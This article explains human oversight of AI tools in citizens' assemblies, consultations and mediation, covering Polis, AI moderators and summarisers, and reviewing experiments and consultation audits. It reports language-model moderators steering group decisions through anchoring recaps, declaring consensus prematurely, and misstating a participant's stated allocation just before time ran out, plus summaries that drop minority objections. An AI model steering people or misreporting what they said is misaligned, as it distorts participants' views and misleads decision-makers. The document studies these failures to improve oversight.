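# Human oversight of AI in public deliberation and mediation

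## What AI does in a deliberation or a mediation, and what oversight means

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question before a group or an authority decides. In mediation, a third party helps people in dispute reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. Public bodies, researchers and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both to manage group discussions, summarise thousands of comments, draft wording that opponents might accept, and flag contributions that look abusive or false. Human oversight here means the arrangements by which people check the AI's work and can correct or reject it.

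### Deliberation and mediation

The best-known form of deliberation is probably the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes a two-stage selection. Organisers send invitations, often 10,000 to 30,000, to people picked at random, and then select a group from those who reply that broadly resembles the community. The members learn about the issue, talk in moderated sessions and write recommendations. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland note in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for using AI in deliberation.

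A deliberative poll also gives a sample of the public, a few hundred people at most, information and has them discuss it. It ends without a vote. Participants fill in long surveys that show how their views have changed, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. An online consultation is usually open to anyone, and it is deliberation only in a loose sense, since many people post a comment without engaging with anybody else's.

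All of these normally produce advice. Elected representatives keep the final decision, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, points out at the start of its report on AI and citizen participation. The OECD also says in its *Introduction* that it has collected more than 800 cases of deliberation by representative groups of citizens since 1971.

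Mediation aims for terms that the named parties accept. According to *Notes on Mediation*, by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021), the parties are usually free to choose the mediator, set the scope of the talks, work out their own solution and leave at any time. The mediator helps them communicate and has no authority to impose anything.

The important difference for oversight is whether the people affected can reject the result. A party to a mediation can refuse to sign a draft they dislike, but a resident whose comment is misread in a consultation has no such veto, and the council may act on the misreading without the resident knowing.

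Suppose 1,000 residents discuss a disputed local plan, and the council will read only a two-page summary of the discussion. Twenty residents raise an objection that nobody else does, for example that closing a certain road would cut off the only step-free route to a clinic. They may be right, but theirs is a minority view in the simple sense that few participants share it.

The case above is invented, but the use of AI it describes is ordinary. In 2024 the city of Cambridge consulted residents on a design code for its northern neighbourhoods, and staff used an AI tool to analyse the comments and generate a report. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* gives the consultation team's own estimate that the tool saved about half the time needed for the analysis. This estimate does not show whether the report would have included an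 objection raised by 2% of respondents.

### The problem of scale

James Fishkin, the political scientist behind deliberative polling, has long argued that three democratic aims conflict: political equality (every voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through together). Institutions tend to achieve two at the expense of the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each pair. A mass vote delivers equality and participation with little deliberation. An online forum may offer participation and deliberation, but organised interests and unequal access skew it. A deliberative poll combines equality with deliberation but includes only a small share of the public.

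Much of this is a matter of staff time. The OECD reports that organisers of deliberative processes generally split participants into groups of six to eight, so 1,000 residents would need at least 125 groups, each with a moderator. Reading responses is also slow. In the United Kingdom, a government consultation that draws 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months on average, or one month per analyst for every 400 responses. At that rate, one person would need about ten weeks to read the 1,000 comments on the local plan. France's national consultation of 2019 gathered 1.9 million online submissions, which would take one analyst nearly 400 years if they were of similar length.

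With software, an extra participant requires only a little more computing, and Enríquez and colleagues base much of their case on this. But easier processing is only certain to help with participation, one corner of Fishkin's triangle. If a process admits 1,000 people instead of 100 but loses the rarest views before they reach the council, it has arguably given up equality for participation.

### Four jobs, and a choice in each

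An **AI moderator** is software that manages a live discussion, including its speaking turns, questions, recaps and civility. Many papers call it a "facilitator". In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 people together online for three days on a Stanford platform, where an automated moderator divided up speaking time and encouraged everyone to join in. Such moderators can be simple. In a Stanford deliberation with more than 11,000 participants, according to the online publication Democracy Technologies, the software checked for toxic language and made sure everybody got a chance to speak, but did not ask people to clarify what they meant.

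Any moderator has to choose how to divide speaking time. Equal turns can favour familiar arguments, even though they look neutral. A resident worried about a local clinic may have to explain a problem the group has never heard of, while a neighbour complaining about parking can rely on everyone already knowing the argument.

**Summarising** involves deciding which comments make the same point. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, the same 2% as in the local plan. A summarising tool might put those 200 under a general heading such as "community impact" and lose the specific concern. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis, a Thai civic group, decided against AI summaries of its discussions for a similar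 reason. Other organisers may never decide whether to use them, since everyday meeting software now produces summaries automatically, as De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum point out in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026).

**Drafting group statements.** A group statement is a short text meant to express what a group's members can jointly endorse. An AI mediator is software that takes in the views of several people or parties and proposes wording or terms they might all accept. The most studied example is the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind. The drafter must choose whether to aim for the highest average approval or for a text that the person who likes it least can tolerate. Tessler and colleagues describe earlier experiments with both targets. With 980 residents on one side and 20 on the other, the two targets could produce very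 different texts. In a two-party mediation, the average hardly matters because either party alone can block the deal.

**Judging claims or conduct.** Someone has to decide whether a post is abusive or a factual claim is wrong, and what happens to the contribution in the meantime. On Your Priorities, a participation platform, software flags suspect text and a human administrator decides whether to take it down. The software blocks images and videos first, and the administrator then decides whether to unblock them. The platform's builder told Democracy Technologies that they are treated differently because text is rarely illegal, whereas pictures can more easily break the law.

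Enríquez and colleagues maintain that AI can prompt reflection, synthesise opinions and moderate without making judgements on the participants' behalf. This seems right for prompting reflection but is hard to accept for synthesis and moderation. Treating two comments as one, for example, is a judgement about what their writers meant, whether an analyst or a program does it.

### Language models and vote-based tools

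Most of the newer tools rely on a large language model, a program that calculates which word is likely to come next in a text. It produces whole paragraphs by predicting one word after another. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further on examples and human ratings until it responds usefully to instructions such as "summarise these comments".

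A language model summarizes comments by writing new prose based on them. Capable models often do this accurately, but word prediction alone doesn't tie the phrase "most residents" to a count, or a given sentence to a given comment, unless the designers add a step that does. The same comments can also produce a different summary on a second run. This is why it matters that a summary is traceable, meaning that each claim can be followed back to the contributions it rests on.

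Polis, an open-source tool that dates from 2012, groups participants without any language model. People submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis* (2021), explain the steps that follow:

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote becomes +1, a disagree −1 and a pass 0. Where a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it.
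2. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, compresses the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike tend to sit close together.
3. A clustering routine divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn, and the software keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups.
4. For each statement, the software estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies these probabilities to get a consensus score.

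Multiplying the groups' levels of support protects sizeable minorities. With two groups of 600 and 400 people, a statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one has 66% support overall but scores 0.27. A statement with 65% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.42.

Polis does little for a group of 20 residents who vote like their neighbours on everything except the clinic. Its map will place them among their neighbours. Their statement may also stop being shown, because the published formula for choosing what to show next gives more weight to statements that win agreement. After 100 votes each, a statement with 60 agreements has about 400 times the weight of one with two, if nothing else differs. New statements get a temporary boost, and statements that help to tell participants apart also get more weight. The group's statement and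 its votes still remain in the data, where anyone with access can find them.

### Who does the overseeing

In human-in-the-loop review, an AI output has no effect until a person has checked and approved it. Text screening on Your Priorities meets this definition because flagged text stays up until an administrator acts. Image screening does not, because it blocks images before a person has checked them.

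The definition leaves open who the person is, and some candidates are much better placed than others to notice a missing objection. The organiser, here the council's consultation team, has every comment on file and could compare them with the summary. But the team also has a deadline and presumably bought the tool to avoid reading everything. Both make overreliance more likely, meaning that the team accepts an output it would have rejected after a proper check.

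A professional moderator or mediator knows both what people wrote and what they meant, but only in the conversations he or she attended. With 125 groups, most of the 20 objectors would sit at different tables, so a moderator who heard about the clinic would usually hear about it from only one person.

Participants are the natural people to check whether a text represents them. In ratification, the people whose views an AI output is meant to express approve, correct or reject it. Weinberg wants organisers to have participants ratify any summary before it goes to decision-makers. But if a summary omits an objection held by 20 of 1,000 participants, catching the omission depends on those 20 turning up to read the draft. The other 980 never held the objection, so they have no particular reason to notice that it is missing.

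An outside auditor has no stake in the result and can examine the tool as well as the text. But sampling is a poor way to find rare views. An auditor who reads 50 of the 1,000 comments at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20. The OECD's *What can governments do?* recommends AI audits, openness about where governments use AI, and a route for complaints. Weinberg notes, however, that there is no established international standard for AI tools in deliberation, so an auditor must first decide which criteria to use.

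### Formal power and power in practice

An arbiter is whoever settles in practice what was said, what is true or what was agreed, with or without formal power. Formal power is power granted by rules, such as the council's power over the local plan. Mediators lack it, and according to UNCITRAL, many jurisdictions also bar them from later serving as judge or arbitrator in the same dispute unless the parties agree otherwise.

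Power in practice is harder to see, but it can be studied in Polis because the system's workings are public. In *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and traced the results to developers, conveners and participants. The developers fixed the number of groups at between two and five, so no conversation could end with a report of only one group or more than five. The conveners wrote the opening statements, decided which new ones to accept and controlled who heard about the exercise. Participants worked within those limits and had access to less than half of the statements. Even so, press coverage and official reports routinely present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff also found that the exported groups cannot be reproduced from the vote data alone, partly because each round of calculation starts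 from the previous one. The paper advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting closes.

The developers of Polis in effect decide how many opinion groups a city appears to have, though no rule gave them that authority. No rule authorised the firms that sell summarising tools either, yet Weinberg argues that public bodies have in effect delegated to them decisions about which voices to surface. In the case of the local plan, the councillors will debate and vote with full legal authority, but they will rely on a two-page summary. A councillor can ask the official responsible what the summary leaves out, but the official may not know if a language model wrote it and she approved it in a hurry.

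## Moderating a live discussion

In a discussion of a local plan, a moderator repeatedly decides when to step in, whom to address, what to repeat back, and when to treat a question as settled. These decisions can keep an objection off the record, even though none of them is about the plan itself. Suppose a resident is halfway through explaining why closing a road would cut off the clinic, and the moderator moves the group on to parking. The full objection never gets into the transcript, so anyone who later checks the summary against the transcript won't notice that it's missing.

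### Fixed rules and written interventions

Some software makes these decisions by following fixed rules. The best-known example is Stanford's video-conferencing platform, which manages the speaking queue and the agenda, nudges people who have been silent, and leaves some of the moderating to the participants. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes the platform as self-moderating. Organisers can set it up to copy the moderation practices of deliberative polls.

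When a language model moderates, the software instead sends it the transcript so far and a set of instructions, and the model returns either a message for the group or a signal to stay silent.

An organiser can read the rules of a queue before the event and know fairly precisely what it will do, with no risk of it misquoting anyone. But a queue can't ask a resident which entrance to the clinic she means, or notice that nobody answered her. A language model can do both, though only by writing new sentences about what people said, and those sentences may be wrong or slanted in ways nobody planned.

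### The Finnish experiment

Probably the best test of rule-based moderation was the Citizens' Parliament, a deliberative poll run in November 2023 by university researchers, the Finnish parliament and the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' own report, describes the design. The organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part. A lottery sent 237 of them to online groups with Stanford's automated moderator, 234 to online groups with human moderators, and 200 to face-to-face groups with human moderators. Each group had about ten members and spent a weekend discussing four citizens' initiatives, two about drugs and two about fuel taxes.

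The same people moderated online and face to face. They had four training sessions and written instructions to step in only if the discussion dried up or if somebody dominated it, took no part, or was disrespectful. The automated moderator worked the same way, according to Grönlund and colleagues.

Jäske (2024) presented early results while the statistical analysis was still under way. The table gives average support for each initiative, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after the weekend.

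| Initiative | Automated moderator, online | Human moderator, online | Human moderator, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices moderate | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish the diesel vehicle tax | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |

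Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. People also learned a similar amount. The share of factual questions they answered correctly rose from about 0.3 in every setting to 0.51 with the automated moderator, 0.58 with human moderators online and 0.54 face to face. Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that the degree of change differed slightly but that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall.

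The differences on the fuel initiatives seem more than "slight". Support for keeping fuel prices moderate fell by 0.4 points with the automated moderator, 1.4 with human moderators online and 1.8 face to face. On the drug initiatives, opinions shifted a little more in the automated groups than in the online groups with human moderators. Jäske notes that fuel taxation was technical and hard to discuss, while the drug questions were easier. A human moderator may therefore matter most when people struggle with the topic, but with only 20 to 25 groups in each setting, the pattern could also be due to chance.

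More than 90% of participants were satisfied with the event as a whole, but satisfaction was lowest in the groups with the automated moderator. People in those groups were also the least likely to feel that others listened to them, that they had an important role, or that they dared to say what they really thought, and they rated their moderator the least even-handed. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports Grönlund's comment that the setting did not seem to affect the participants' experience significantly. That is hard to reconcile with Jäske's slides, which describe statistically significant differences in how people rated the discussions.

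People found software with fixed rules less fair than a person, which is a little surprising. Perhaps they judged fairness by whether anyone held back the loudest speakers and drew out the quiet ones, tasks that Jäske says kept the human moderators busy.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the moderator. The online groups with human moderators met on Zoom and the automated groups met on Stanford's platform, so any difference between them could come from the platform. All participants also got the same briefing pack and questioned the same experts, which may account for much of the change in opinion whoever was moderating. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, states that the team expected from the outset to find no difference in opinion change. An experiment of this size can easily miss a moderate difference, so finding none only weakly supports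 that prediction.

Still, people did learn from discussions with automated moderation, and Herne told Lovio that it costs considerably less. This is a serious argument for automation when a council needs 125 moderators and can afford ten.

### When to step in

Language models seem to intervene in discussions too readily. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, collected excerpts of six consecutive comments from forums, debates and public consultations. They asked ten people and six language models whether a moderator should step in, either to encourage good behaviour or to discourage bad. Most of the people thought most of the discussions needed no intervention. The models recommended intervening much more often, especially with praise and encouragement.

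In 36 cases, no human judge agreed with the majority of the models. Tsirmpas and colleagues examined the five starkest cases and found people telling stories and comparing experiences without quarrelling. One was a conversation about gender and the changing job market. The models apparently identified a chance to be supportive where the human judges saw nothing to fix.

The ten people were computational social scientists, though, not working moderators. The models were open ones from 2024 and early 2025, far weaker than current systems. In another test, the models had to predict when real moderators would speak in transcripts. Some predicted an intervention almost every time and others almost never, so the tendency to intervene probably depends a good deal on the model and the instructions.

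Whichever model they use, designers have to decide what triggers a message. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, describe an unusually explicit trigger:

1. Every ten seconds the software checks the chat for new messages.
2. If there is one, a language model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate argument against the option the group is drifting towards.
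3. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes the message. Otherwise the software stays silent.
4. If somebody posts in the meantime, the software throws the message away and starts again.

The researchers chose the threshold of 70 using a scoring guide and some pilot conversations. This is a judgement call, but a visible one. An organiser who finds that the moderator speaks too often can raise the threshold, and a log of the scores would show how often the software came close to speaking.

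### Whom to address

The clinic objection is a typical case of information that only one person in the discussion has. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group knows only some of the facts and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Groups are usually bad at this because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had a human moderator, and some had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as moderator. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

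Groups with the AI moderator mentioned 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help. The human moderators made no significant difference, but they were ordinary recruits without training, so the result doesn't show how professionals would do. The AI probably helped partly because it kept calling on people by name. It addressed an individual member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human moderators, almost a quarter of whom never addressed anyone in particular. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-moderated groups, compared with 47% of groups with a human moderator and 39% of those with no help.

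Groups with an AI moderator did not make better decisions. Of these groups, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Córdova and colleagues got a more encouraging result. In their experiment, 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a faculty job. Without a moderator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. With an AI moderator that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the figure was the same when the AI wrote to each member privately. The AI did not know the candidates' ratings, so it can't have given the answer away.

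Several things could explain why the AI helped in the hiring task but not in the choice of city. Alsobay and colleagues had distributed the facts so that all five members initially favoured the same wrong city, and new facts had to overcome that shared first impression. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to compare their information anyway. The task was also close to counting, since participants knew that the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings was the right one.

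Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with an AI moderator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may come from groups where two people already had the right answer and the third came to agree. Scoring by majority vote would show how large that part is.

The increase in shared facts is probably the more useful result for the local plan. The clinic's step-free route is the sort of fact that doesn't come up until somebody asks the right person. Extra agreement is less useful there, because there is no correct answer on a road closure to check it against.

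In the hiring task, groups whose AI moderator wrote to everyone brought out an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a moderator. Groups whose AI sent private messages averaged 1.9, which is not a significant gain. Participants also liked the public version better, and some who received private messages complained that everyone was getting different ones.

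But some people keep quiet because they are afraid to disagree with their boss, and naming them in front of the group could make matters worse. An AI moderator could pass on their views without attribution. Lee and Lee (2026) tried this in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who held the minority view. The junior member could write privately to the AI, which reworded the message and posted it as its own. The AI mixed these messages with counterarguments it had generated, so nobody could tell which were which.

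The junior members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they thought a machine had written them, and the juniors had to watch the group ignore their views. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied. Across all conditions, including groups without AI, the final decision matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time.

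The explanation is believable, although the study covers only twenty-four groups and Lee and Lee describe it as ongoing. An organiser could have the software label a relayed message as coming from a participant, without saying which one. In a group of four with one obvious dissenter, this would do little to hide who sent it.

### What to repeat

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that recaps are the most harmless thing a moderator does. It reports two experiments with 879 people, who worked in groups of three to decide how to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. Each group discussed three of the charities in each of three rounds. In each round, every member first chose a percentage split alone, the group then chatted by text for five minutes, and every member chose a final split. Groups that ended closer to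 agreement had more influence on where the money went.

The smaller experiment, with 204 people, compared three fast, inexpensive models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had only a brief instruction to help the group towards consensus on an exact split. In the larger experiment, 675 people took part in three rounds in random order. One round had no moderator, and in another Gemini mainly recapped what people had said. In the remaining round, Gemini had a list of six common problems, such as one person dominating or everybody agreeing too quickly, and was supposed to speak only when it detected one.

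The main question was whether moderation brought the three members' splits closer together. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a moderator, 31.8 with the recapping moderator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. The differences were not statistically significant. Moderators also had little room to increase agreement, because the median group without one already ended in complete agreement.

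Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting moderator than with no moderator, and 3.8 points less with the recapping one. An even split among the three charities would give each about 33%, so 5.5 points is roughly a sixth of an even share. This is an example of **steering**, in which the AI, rather than the participants' own reasons, shifts what a group decides, whether or not anyone intended it. Here the designers clearly meant to avoid it, since they had instructed both moderators not to introduce ideas of their own.

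Parisi and colleagues think the recaps acted as anchors. An anchor is a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it simply because they have seen it. When one person floats an extreme split and the moderator restates it in percentages, the split can start to look like a serious option.

A published chat from the smaller experiment shows how this might happen. A participant using the name Bear wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another, Alligator, had given the orphans nothing but was quite willing to change. Eight seconds later, Gemini posted a recap of both splits, including the 0% for orphans. Within ten seconds, Bear offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0 to the group and restated it until everybody had agreed. It also asked twice whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans.

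The moderator can also introduce an anchor. In another chat, GPT-5 mini opened by offering three splits before anyone had proposed one, and two of the three participants later answered with an option letter. It then repeatedly averaged participants' numbers into a joint proposal. Towards the end, one participant wrote that the rainforest charity should get 20%, but GPT-5 mini entered 40% for that person. It posted the incorrect average four seconds before time ran out, so nobody could correct it.

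The anchoring explanation is plausible but unproven. Parisi and colleagues inferred it from transcripts and did not test a moderator that leaves numbers out of its recaps. Anchoring explains the movement in allocations better than it explains why the same charity lost money under both moderators. If recaps alone caused the shifts, the recapping moderator should have caused the larger one, but it caused the smaller one.

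The steering analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not designed the experiment around it. They compared nine charities under two moderators, and 18 comparisons would produce about one false alarm by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The shift for the women's fund passed a much stricter threshold of 0.1%, so it is probably not a fluke, but researchers should repeat the test with steering as the main question.

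Participants preferred having an AI moderator to having none, many of them because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. But how often each of the three members spoke varied about as much with a moderator as without one. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

Calling this an illusion may be slightly too strong. Right after each round, participants' average rating of how heard and understood they felt was 4.5 out of 5 without a moderator and 4.4 with either AI. The supposed illusion appears only in the reasons they gave afterwards for their preference. A moderator can also include a quiet person without getting them to speak more often, for example by bringing the group back to a point it had skipped, and a count of turns wouldn't capture this. Still, the result rules out using participants' praise as evidence that everyone got an equal say.

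The models with the brief instruction also wrote much more than the participants. In five minutes, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words, while the three participants together wrote 116. In the discussions GPT-5 mini moderated, it wrote 579 and the participants wrote 100. The more detailed instructions in the larger experiment reduced Gemini's output to 186 words when it recapped and 120 when it looked for problems.

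These findings come from five-minute text chats between strangers, most of whom agreed quite easily. No chats had a human moderator for comparison, so a person who recaps the discussion might anchor a group just as much. But a human moderating one table would affect only that table, whereas the same model with the same instructions could moderate all 125 tables.

### When to close

In the chat about the orphans' charity, Gemini announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes into the five-minute discussion. One participant argued only afterwards that the government already contributes a lot to child services. The others had two minutes left to discuss whether this was true or relevant, but congratulated each other instead.

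The instructions probably played a part in this. Gemini's task in that chat was to move the group towards consensus on an exact split, and nothing else counted as success. The recapping moderator in the larger experiment had a better definition, which also counted a group as finished if it explicitly recognised a stable disagreement. An organiser of the local plan discussion would want a clause like that, because otherwise the moderator may keep pressing the person worried about the clinic until she gives in.

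Another safeguard is to have the moderator question quick agreement. Córdova and colleagues did this with devil's advocate messages, which most participants received at some point. The problem-spotting moderator in the charity experiment checked whether people really agreed and asked for their reasons. Its most frequent diagnosis was hasty or unexplained agreement, with 636 cases. However, it reported a problem in more than half of its checks, which seems like a lot for groups that were getting on so well, and nobody tested whether the diagnoses were right.

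Agreement rose slightly less with this moderator than with no moderator. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a moderator that checks for real agreement might lower measured agreement a little, since some people will admit that they don't agree. This is one reason not to judge moderators by how much consensus they produce.

### Using AI before the group meets

An organiser can avoid many of these problems by using the AI before the discussion instead of during it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them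 state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot was supposed to tell people who asked it for facts to look them up themselves.

A language model then scored the group discussions on a standard index of discussion quality, which covers criteria such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, a modest effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group scored higher than about 62% of the video groups. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing, so writing alone seems to have improved discussions very little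 on average. The benefit was largest in groups whose members disagreed.

One weakness is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, served as both chatbot and judge. People who have just chatted with it for seven minutes may pick up a way of arguing that it scores highly. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, and they report high agreement. These checks make the problem less likely but don't rule it out, since the other model was also Google's and the sample people checked was small.

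The timing of opinion changes matters more for oversight. Participants who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions after talking to it, while everyone else tended to do so after talking to the group. Maybe the chatbot users thought harder and sooner. But if the chatbot favored one side, it would do so in private, where no other participant could object. A supervisor would have to read a sample of the conversations, with the participants' consent, and check whether opinions on a topic shift in one direction during the seven minutes with the chatbot.

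### What a supervisor can watch for

Nobody can follow 125 discussions at once. A supervisor can look in on a few of them, though, and have software flag others, provided that he or she has the authority to pause or correct the moderator. The experiments suggest several signs of trouble:

- The AI writes more than all the participants together. This is easy to count automatically, and the cure may be as simple as stricter instructions.
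- An option or a number appears in the moderator's message before any participant has mentioned it, or one person's tentative suggestion keeps coming back in the recaps.
- Somebody repeats or corrects a point straight after a recap. The recap may have got it wrong, and the supervisor should see whether the next one puts it right.
- The moderator declares agreement with plenty of time left, after a few replies like "ok" from people who wanted something else a minute earlier.
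- A quiet member answers when the moderator calls on them, but adds nothing new. Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts for this reason, and a supervisor could do the same with new arguments.

High satisfaction scores offer little reassurance about an AI moderator's effect on a discussion. In the larger charity experiment, satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 with no moderator and with each of the two AI moderators, including the one that coincided with the largest shift in how the money was allocated.

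Steering of that kind also can't be seen from inside a single discussion. Each group's split looked like an ordinary decision, and the shift appeared only when the researchers compared groups with and without the AI. An organiser could do the same by giving a random selection of tables a human moderator, or none, and comparing their decisions with those of the AI-moderated tables. With twenty such tables out of 125, the organiser could detect only a large difference. Parisi and colleagues had 225 groups, and each tried all three conditions.

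## Summarising what people said

When the 125 tables have finished, someone has to turn what 1,000 residents said into the two pages the council will read. An AI tool typically transcribes any speech, sorts the contributions into themes, selects the points to include, puts them into words and cuts the result to length. An organiser can also paste everything into a language model and ask for a summary. This involves the same choices, but nobody can see which step dropped an objection.

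Summaries go wrong in four main ways. For the clinic objection, they would look like this:

- **Omission:** the summary doesn't mention the clinic.
- **Misattribution:** it mentions the clinic but credits the objection to local shopkeepers.
- **Invention:** it reports that residents asked for a new bus to the clinic, which nobody did.
- **Slanted wording:** it refers to "some questions about clinic access", when 20 people said they would lose their only way in.

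To catch the last three, a checker can look for the source of each sentence in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no sentence to check. Omission may also be the most common error. Lin (2026) reports in *OmitEHR* that evaluations of AI summaries of patient records now find it more often than any other failure. Patient records are not consultations, but both involve reducing a lot of text to a short summary. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, calls a part of the conversation that the summary ignores a "missed turn".

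### Transcription

Speech recognition still makes many mistakes with some speakers. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, tested a leading open-source system on thirteen men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most often, the system replaced a word with another, usually one that sounded similar, and most of these replacements changed the meaning. For example, an objection to losing a ramp might be transcribed as an objection to losing a lamp.

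These errors are consistently more common for certain regional accents and dialects across many languages, according to *Lost in Transcription* (2026). A few wrong words usually don't obscure the point of a long speech, but if a resident mentions the clinic only once, in a short remark, a single error may remove the only word that shows what the remark was about.

Software that cleans up a transcript can also remove short remarks. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government Mediated through a GenAI Tool* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents VoicesView, which finds and summarises public comments from council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. It ignores comments of fewer than 200 characters to filter out remarks like "Can you hear me now?" This removes 279 of 2,218 comments, or about one in eight. Many of them are probably noise, but the filter would also remove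 a substantive comment such as "You'd be closing the only way I can get to the clinic."

### Sorting into themes

The choice of model has a large effect on the themes identified. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 91% to 96% accuracy. But when the models could name each comment's main argument freely, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments.

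Some of this disagreement is harmless. One convenience store worker complained that a minimum stock of perishable food would go to waste. The models labelled the comment "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". All three labels are reasonable, and the 1.4% depends partly on how similar two labels must be to count as the same. Still, a policymaker who reads about wasted food may look for a different solution from one who reads about burdens on small businesses.

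Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts raised full agreement to 29.9%. Najera and colleagues argue that a list like this hides differences in interpretation without resolving them. The models also didn't apply the list especially well, matching a human-coded sample between 41% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. For the local plan, a list written in advance would probably include parking, traffic, shops and accessibility, but it would include the clinic only if somebody had already thought of it.

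### Selecting and compressing

Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy is a useful real case because the government published the responses as well as the summary. *Summary of Inputs* (2026), from ISED, the ministry responsible for innovation and industry, describes over 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 people. The ministry used survey software and four language models to find common themes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, so any faults should be attributed to the whole process and not just to the models.

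Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official summaries of two topics, each six sentences long, with 5,253 responses. The method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A response's coverage score is its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary. On education and skills, the average score was 0.514, compared with an average of 0.565 if six randomly picked responses had been used as the summary. On safety and public trust, the figures were 0.533 and 0.579.

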